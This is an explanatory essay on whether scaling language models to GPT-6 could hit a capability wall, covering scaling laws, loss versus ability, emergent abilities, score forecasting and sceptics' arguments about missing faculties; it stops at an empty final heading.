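# Could scaling language models to GPT-6 have hit a capability wall?

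## What would count as a capability wall at GPT-6?

A capability wall is a point past which making language models larger no longer makes them more capable. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The best-known series is GPT, from the American company OpenAI, which also runs the chatbot ChatGPT. For most of the series' history, each numbered GPT was much larger than the one before and could do things its predecessor couldn't.

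People have long disputed whether that would continue. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in March 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind all these models, was "hitting a wall". According to Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scale, told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from enlarging the main stage of training had flattened. Some people expected the wall at around GPT-6, often arguing that nobody understands thinking well enough to build all of it.

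OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but the release doesn't fully settle whether scaling hit a capability wall. The number "6" no longer means what it did when people made the prediction, and people use "wall" for several things that can occur separately.

### How developers make a language model

A model receives text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training adjusts these parameters.

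Most of the adjusting of a model's parameters happens in pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how developers start from random parameters and run the model over a long sequence of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks how much probability the model gave the token that actually followed, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

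The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit of error, and one given a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity, and lower values are better. It should be measured on text the model has not seen, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising. OpenAI uses its own internal code for this. The notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of its GPT-4.5 team, who regarded that code as their best test because they knew it had never been made public.

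Scaling pretraining means using more parameters and more text, and therefore more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate these inputs to the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly ways of using intelligence that pretraining has already produced (Pachocki, 2026).

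Those other methods make up post-training. In fine-tuning, developers give the base model examples of the kind of answer they want and train it to predict them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or a program that runs the code the model wrote. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. To scale reinforcement learning, a company needs more tasks that it can grade reliably and enough compute for the model to attempt them many times.

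For years, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI. Around September 2024, new techniques produced "reasoning models", which write out long chains of working before they answer. These techniques made tripling the post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI called the tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies with the benchmark.

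Compute also matters after training. A finished model uses inference compute when it answers, and uses more of it when it reasons at greater length. According to Obsolete, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a favourable case for this. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores on an index of varied tasks at each of its five effort settings. From the lowest setting to "high", the score rose from 43 to 55 and the time per task rose from about 3 minutes to 8. The top setting took 19 minutes and added two points.

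A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among pretraining, post-training and inference. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, interviewed in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describes this as a three-way trade-off. The returns to one use may run out before the returns to the others.

### What the number after "GPT" means

| Model | Release | Notes |
|---|---|---|
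| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion parameters |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | The model behind ChatGPT at its launch that November |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 100 times the training compute of GPT-3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Handles speech and images as well as text |
| o1 | September 2024 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times the training compute of GPT-4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning model |
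| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less training compute than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | November 2025 to July 2026 | Six releases in eight months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Size not public |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Autumn 2026 | Cheaper models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Astra for the hardest work, Sol for everyday use |

The OpenAI team member quoted in *GPT 4.5* describes a former convention that treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment" in compute, so half a number meant a tenfold increase. The estimates in *notes and updates on gpt 5* fit this convention, with compute growing roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

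The convention let people talk about GPT-6 years before it existed. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations to stay on trend. Another hundredfold increase gives 10²⁹ for GPT-6, ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4. The question "Will scaling to GPT-6 hit a wall?" was about a model of that size, whatever its eventual name.

GPT-5 broke the convention. It was a family of models with a router that chose among them, and OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller base model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did this because post-training had better returns at the time and because, under pressure from competitors, it lacked the time and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. In Tokyo that February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as products of pretraining and said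 that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning. The decimals also became less informative. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-5.5 a new pretraining run, but nothing in its name indicated this.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return at least partly to the old pattern by using more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did. Artificial Analysis notes that the company has not disclosed the model's size or parameter count, and the figures in circulation are rumour. Training compute is also hard to define. Epoch AI counts only the final run and excludes the preceding experiments, which can cost much more. It leaves open whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model trained on text the large one wrote.

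Still, Astra is very unlikely to be the 10²⁹-operation model of the old argument. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that building a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which he thought unrealistic. He expected no new run of even 10²⁷ operations before 2027. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That is under a thousandth of what the old rule assigns to a GPT-6. OpenAI may use more compute than Anthropic does, but hardly a thousand times more.

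OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" (getting a model to do what people intend) rather than size alone. Astra is therefore good evidence about whether progress continued into the generation named GPT-6, but hardly any evidence about what a model trained with ten thousand times GPT-4's compute could do.

### Three meanings of "wall"

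People in this dispute often cite two measures of ability alongside the loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, so that models from different years can be compared even if they were not all run on the same tests. The time horizon, associated with the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

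**A stall in loss** occurs when larger pretraining runs stop lowering the loss as the scaling law predicts. To detect one, a company would have to train a base model with, say, ten times the compute of the last, test both on the same unseen text, and find the new loss well above the predicted value. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's published losses differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. This isn't enough to establish a stall, because a company that spent those years on post-training instead of larger pretraining runs would see flat losses even if the scaling law still held. Sutskever's remark to Reuters was a claim about this kind of wall. Obsolete distinguished it at the time from the claim that deep learning as a whole had stopped, since o1 had just shown another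 way to make progress.

**A resource limit** means that data, chips, power or money run short while the scaling law still holds. The largest training runs would stop growing even though each increase still brought the improvement the law predicts. OpenAI came near this in 2025. You estimated that it had around 500,000 of the specialised chips called GPUs at the start of that year, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have occupied about half of them for three months, while customers and experiments needed them too. Such a limit may only delay larger runs until new data centres open.

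**A missing ability** is a different sort of failure, in which models keep improving at some things, perhaps most, but never gain an ability that matters. The evidence would be a skill on which scores stay near the floor from one generation to the next while the ECI climbs, and don't improve with more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or a better harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns). A much-discussed candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training and retain what is learned, as people do on the job. Harnesses complicate the test. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work in Codex, the company's coding tool, so it can use something it found hours before although its parameters have not changed. People disagree about whether that counts as continual learning or a substitute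 for it. No number of failures can prove that models will never gain an ability, because a single new model could still refute the claim.

These walls can occur separately because loss and ability are only loosely related. GPT-4o and the later o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, as the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) shows.

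*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, suggests that a complete stall in loss would, at least for a time, slow progress in ability without ending it. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their ECI scores to their base models' loss and their release dates. With loss held fixed, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at which the best such models were improving overall. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75% of the full rate, and Ivanov doubts that it applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, especially if post-training had become the only way to improve.

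Conversely, the loss can fall smoothly while an ability never arrives, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Even an accurate forecast of the loss therefore doesn't establish what a model will be able to do. Suppose that one token in ten thousand depends on some rare and difficult piece of reasoning, and that the model's error on each of those tokens is ten bits. Together they add only a thousandth of a bit to the loss, so the curve would look much the same whether or not the model ever learned the skill. Ivanov gives a more extreme example of the mismatch between loss and ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to something that does occur, yet it could be highly capable in every other way. When OpenAI published its losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on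 Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

Resource limits and stalls in loss are harder to tell apart from outside, because a resource limit can cause a stall. According to Obsolete, OpenAI employees and other researchers told The Information in 2024 that companies were running out of high-quality text, and that filling the gap with text written by models made new models too similar to old ones. A developer short of good text could keep adding parameters and chips and see loss fall less than the formula predicts. The stall would come from the data shortage, and more good text might end it.

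## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave open?

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss before it is trained, based on the losses of smaller models. Much of the argument about a wall depends on the separate question of whether predicting a model's loss also predicts its abilities.

### The loss on one sentence

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, then gives "like" 0.2 and "chocolate" 0.01. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. Scaling papers generally use natural logarithms instead of base 2, so the three errors are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61. Their average, 3.07, is the model's loss on this sentence, also called the cross-entropy loss. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

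Doubling the probability a model gives to the correct token always lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. But no model can bring the average loss down to zero on ordinary text. Many different words can follow "I really like", so even a perfect predictor, whose probabilities matched exactly how often each word follows, would give "chocolate" only a modest probability and still have some loss when it came next.

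### Two formulas

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. (The two lead researchers are now at Anthropic.) They found that the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

N₀ is a fitted constant. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Loss also followed power laws in the amount of text and the training compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The shape of the network made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure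 from these trends in their largest models, though they noted that the loss must eventually flatten out before it reaches zero.

Two years later, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss. The table gives the fitted constants and the corrected values from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

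| Constant | What it sets | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | Size of the penalty for limited parameters | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How fast that penalty shrinks as parameters grow | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | Size of the penalty for limited text | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How fast that penalty shrinks as text grows | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a company with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any increase in compute on parameters. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion.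 They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule regardless of how much text a model would see, which made models trained on less text look worse than necessary. Most of the models in the 2020 study were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained. So although the trends had looked straight over many orders of magnitude, they led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text used to train them.

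### What a hundred times the compute buys

The table starts at Chinchilla's own size, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the original constants, the penalty for limited parameters is 0.0835 and the penalty for limited tokens is 0.1632. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Each further row multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten, and therefore compute by a hundred.

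| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 6 × 10²⁹ | 0.032 | 1.72 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing compute, because a company has to multiply its compute by a hundred each generation to halve the remaining gap. Even then, the absolute gains shrink from 0.12 to 0.06 to 0.03. A second gain of 0.12 would take the loss from 1.81 almost exactly to the floor, which no realistic amount of compute could achieve.

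These differences in loss correspond to small differences in probability. At a loss of 1.94, a model gives the token that actually comes next an average probability of about 14% (a geometric average, since the loss averages logarithms). At 1.81 the probability is about 16%, and at the floor it is about 18%. But the floor only limits how well a model can guess the next token of a particular kind of text, cut into tokens in a particular way. It doesn't limit ability in general, and the formula doesn't indicate how much skill a model would gain from reducing the loss by the last few hundredths.

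This formula contains no wall, because adding parameters and text always lowers the loss, though each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. Under the old numbering convention, GPT-6 would have had ten thousand times GPT-4's compute, and the formula predicts that its reducible loss would have been about a quarter of GPT-4's.

However, the lack of a wall in the formula is weak evidence that no wall exists, because Hoffmann and colleagues chose a kind of curve that always falls. No fit to their data could have produced a sudden stop. The formula's predictions also depend on the developer finding D tokens of fresh text. If a company had to stop at 14 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.78, worse than the 1.75 in the third row.

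### How firm the numbers are

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI couldn't get the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The original constants fitted these points badly. One reason was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the penalty for limited text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best answer.

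With the corrected constants, the hundredfold step from Chinchilla's size takes the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 instead of from 1.94 to 1.81. The reducible loss still falls by a little more than half, so the argument that further gains take more and more compute still holds. The value of the floor, the loss that no model could reach at any size, is less certain. The original formula gives the 700-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.814, which is slightly below the corrected formula's floor of 1.817. The corrected floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the two fits don't necessarily contradict each other. But nobody has measured a floor, and the estimates are extrapolated from models that are far from reaching it.

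Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Some of this difference came from careless fitting, which a better algorithm can fix. But on artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

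Forecasts over a similar range can also succeed. The Marin project, which develops language models in the open, registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model before training it. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a forecast made with a three-hundredth of the compute came within 0.2% of the final loss. The project had trained its small and large models with one consistent recipe, which surely helped. A factor of 300 is well short of the ten thousand that separates GPT-4 from a GPT-6 on the old convention. The loss curve that OpenAI published in November 2026 can't show whether forecasts hold over that larger range, because it plots loss against dates rather than training compute, which Raschka would have preferred.

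### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the overall trend hides differences between them. Some abilities also seemed to appear with no earlier sign.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't rise sharply until about 10²³ operations, so the threshold depends on more than compute.

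The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, since GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. Scale was therefore enough to produce the missing ability, although GPT-3's developers had reasonable grounds to suspect the design.

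Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness usually comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is p⁵. The average number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

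| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

A researcher who gives marks only for a perfect answer sees scores stay near zero and then rise rapidly, while one who counts wrong digits sees steady improvement throughout. Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but GPT-3 models behaved much as this calculation suggests. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in the same outputs, the jump disappeared on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests,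 appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved even while their scores stayed near chance. But they said this improvement didn't let anyone predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the 2023 result had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

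Both sides can be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues give good evidence that many models improve gradually even when their scores jump. But people often care about the score that jumps. Suppose a program is 1,000 tokens long and works only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right produces a working program about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.99% right succeeds nine times in ten. To a programmer, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the error rate fell smoothly. Predicting this would have required choosing the right smooth measure in advance and knowing how it relates to success.

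In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a broader objection based on this gap. They argued that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users. In their view, users care about the new abilities that models have gained with size, and no empirical regularity guarantees that larger models will keep gaining them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that models learn mainly the tasks represented in their training text, in which case more text would eventually stop helping. They also pointed out that a trend can end without warning, as the growth of processor clock speeds did in the 2000s.

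Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what the laws establish, and getting from "the loss will keep falling" to "models will learn to do everything" takes another argument. But their objection doesn't give a reason to expect a wall at any particular size. If no law connects loss to abilities, no law shows that new abilities will stop appearing. The suspicion about training text would give such a reason, but it is a claim about how models learn, which the scaling laws neither support nor refute. Narayanan and Kapoor also allowed that emergent abilities would become predictable if someone found a measure that changes smoothly. They thought this would be hard, and several groups have since tried.

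### Predicting test scores

The simplest way to predict test scores is to plot them against loss and extend the line. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell, rose before falling, jumped, scattered widely or had no visible trend. The pattern also varied within a single test. On a set of common-sense questions, one research group's models improved predictably and another's did not, although both groups had trained on some of the same text.

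The choice of training text seems to explain some of this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when the mix of text stays fixed, models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Still, the relation between loss and ability isn't always predictable, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a better score.

Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful result. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether and fitted scores directly to training compute:

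−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions answered correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each test and distinct from the A and α in the Chinchilla formula. On twelve popular tests, the forecasts were off by an average of 2 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. The error was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

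The two results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with one recipe and predicted less than one order of magnitude ahead. They also excluded from the fit any run that scored within five points of guessing. Their formula works for abilities that have already begun to show, but the dispute about capability walls is mostly about abilities that haven't. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced fixed formulas with a small neural network that learns the shapes of scaling curves from existing models, which cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

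Predicting scores is hardest when models score zero, because there is no trend to extend. One remedy is to track the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, as the Delphi team does. Marin Community expects scores to stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations while those probabilities improve smoothly, and it uses a second fitted curve to convert the probabilities into scores.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found another way, which is to make the test easier. They gave models part of a worked solution along with each question, for instance the first tenth, then the first fifth, and so on. Small models that scored near zero unaided began to get answers right, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. More help had much the same effect as a larger model. van Adrichem and colleagues could therefore fit one curve to model size and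 amount of help together, and read off what a larger model would score with no help at all.

In one version of the method, a stronger model that can see the solution nudges the weaker model's choice of each token. Using Delphi models trained on at most 10²⁰ operations, this version forecast the GSM8K score of a model with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points. The true score was 25.9%, and the standard method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics and the very hard expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

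This is a real advance on the position in 2024, and it weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle, but it is some way from a forecast for GPT-6. The largest Delphi model used only about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. The curves also assume that models in a family differ in little besides size, whereas OpenAI changed its post-training between generations too. Finally, the researchers need a test, usually with worked solutions, before they can fit a curve, so they can't predict abilities nobody has thought to test. There may be many of these. Wei and colleagues remarked that people probably don't know the full range of tasks a language model can already do.

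## Why might gaps in our understanding of cognition stop language models?

Scaling laws give no reason to expect that any particular ability will stay out of reach of language models. People who expect such a limit usually base their argument on the human mind. Nobody can explain how people think in enough detail to build a machine that can do all the same thinking. On this view, a model built without such an explanation will lack something important.

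### The argument in steps

Let F stand for some faculty of the human mind, such as grasping cause and effect or learning from a handful of examples. The argument then goes:

1. Human-level thought needs F.
2. Nobody knows how F works.
3. So nobody has designed F into a language model.
4. Training a model to predict the next token won't produce F unaided, at any scale a company could afford.
5. So language models will stop short of human-level thought, however much they improve at other things.

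Step 1 is plausible for some faculties, but a machine might get the results of F by other means, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Step 2 is mostly true. Step 3 follows from it but matters less than it seems to, because a model can learn abilities that nobody designed into it. GPT-4, for example, learned French grammar from text, using a training procedure that its developers wrote without building in the grammar.

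The argument therefore depends on step 4, which steps 2 and 3 don't support. "We don't understand intelligence, so we can't build it" sounds convincing mainly because it leaves step 4 out. Defending that step requires a positive reason to think that training can't produce F, and therefore some theory of what F is or of what training can do. This is a problem for people who argue from our ignorance of intelligence, because they must claim to know more about F the more confidently they explain why language models can't acquire it.

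Step 4 could hold even if F is possible for a neural network, the kind of program all these models are. For example, it would hold if next-token training could produce F only with a billion times more compute than anyone can buy.

### What sceptics think is missing

**Symbols.** Gary Marcus thinks neural networks lack a reliable way to handle symbols. Handling symbols means applying a rule to every case it covers, even unfamiliar ones. For example, someone who has learned to copy numbers can copy any number. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus discussed a simple network that had learned to copy binary numbers from only even examples, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, it wrote the last digit as 0 too. His March 2022 essay similarly argued that large models do well on inputs like their training text but can fail without warning elsewhere. Marcus wanted hybrids that combine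 neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

A few companies are now trying this, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded one of them, Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but still has holes. He doubts that a model with fixed parameters can come up with truly new ideas. The company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a scaly lattice like a butterfly's wing. That isn't much evidence for Cao's view, because two of Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got designs they thought looked similar, perhaps because scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades.

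Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models lack an internal model of how the world works, which lets people predict what an action will do before they try it. He thinks text is a poor source for such a model. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

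LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts at that level instead of predicting every word or pixel. This lets it ignore details that nobody could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion. But general-purpose world models are still far behind language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that they are about where language models were at the time of GPT-2.

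**Reinforcement learning.** Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning is far more central to human thought than to language models, which he thought had succeeded largely by giving up on it. Developers did use some reinforcement learning after pretraining to nudge models towards answers people liked, but Byrnes dismissed this as fine-tuning.

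One standard form, temporal difference learning, keeps an estimate, V, of how well things are likely to go from each situation. After every step, the learner calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things go better than expected, the error is positive. The learner then raises its estimate for the situation it was in, and can also become more likely to repeat the action it took. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described this algorithm in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system uses it, Transformer reports. Byrnes observed that engineers had struggled to make reinforcement learning work well although brains plainly manage it. He concluded that important ideas about how to do it were still undiscovered.

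Part of Byrnes's 2023 argument is out of date. Companies now train models extensively on problems with checkable answers, and Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. But most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build intelligence without imitating human data. His earlier program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

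Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Models need more examples to learn something, and what they learn transfers less well to new situations. He compared a model to a student who becomes an excellent competitive programmer after 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field had returned to an age of research. He also agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. However, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this problem may be easier to solve than it looks.

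People learn to drive with far less practice than AI systems do. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours before they get a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. This comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since a sixteen-year-old has been learning how objects move since birth. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, thanks to inborn biases that would be little help in predicting how a protein folds.

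Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, expected none of the known methods to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, though he didn't expect progress to stop. He accepted the scaling laws but said they measure prediction error, and he thought further gains would have less and less to do with general intelligence. In his view, a model can solve only problems whose solutions were in its training data and others very close to them. It may therefore do one task superbly and fail at another that any person with the same skill could manage.

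In Ruthenis's account, models lack the ability to keep to a goal through a long project once it has grown more complex than the patterns they have memorised. A larger model knows more patterns, so it gets further before it loses track of the goal. He adds that if the models had even a little real agency, the crude agent programs of early 2023, which ran a model in a loop, would have brought it out.

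This last inference is weak. Even rare errors can ruin most attempts at a long task, as they do with long programs. A model could therefore seem to have no agency when its failures come from a small error rate that further training might reduce.

These accounts conflict. Marcus wants people to build more structure into the machine by hand, while Silver wants a machine that learns more for itself. Several also depart from step 2. If F is reinforcement learning, people already understand a good deal about it. The claim that nobody understands cognition then becomes the weaker claim that nobody has yet found the right learning method, which many well-funded people are looking for.

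### Chess engines and the word "plateau"

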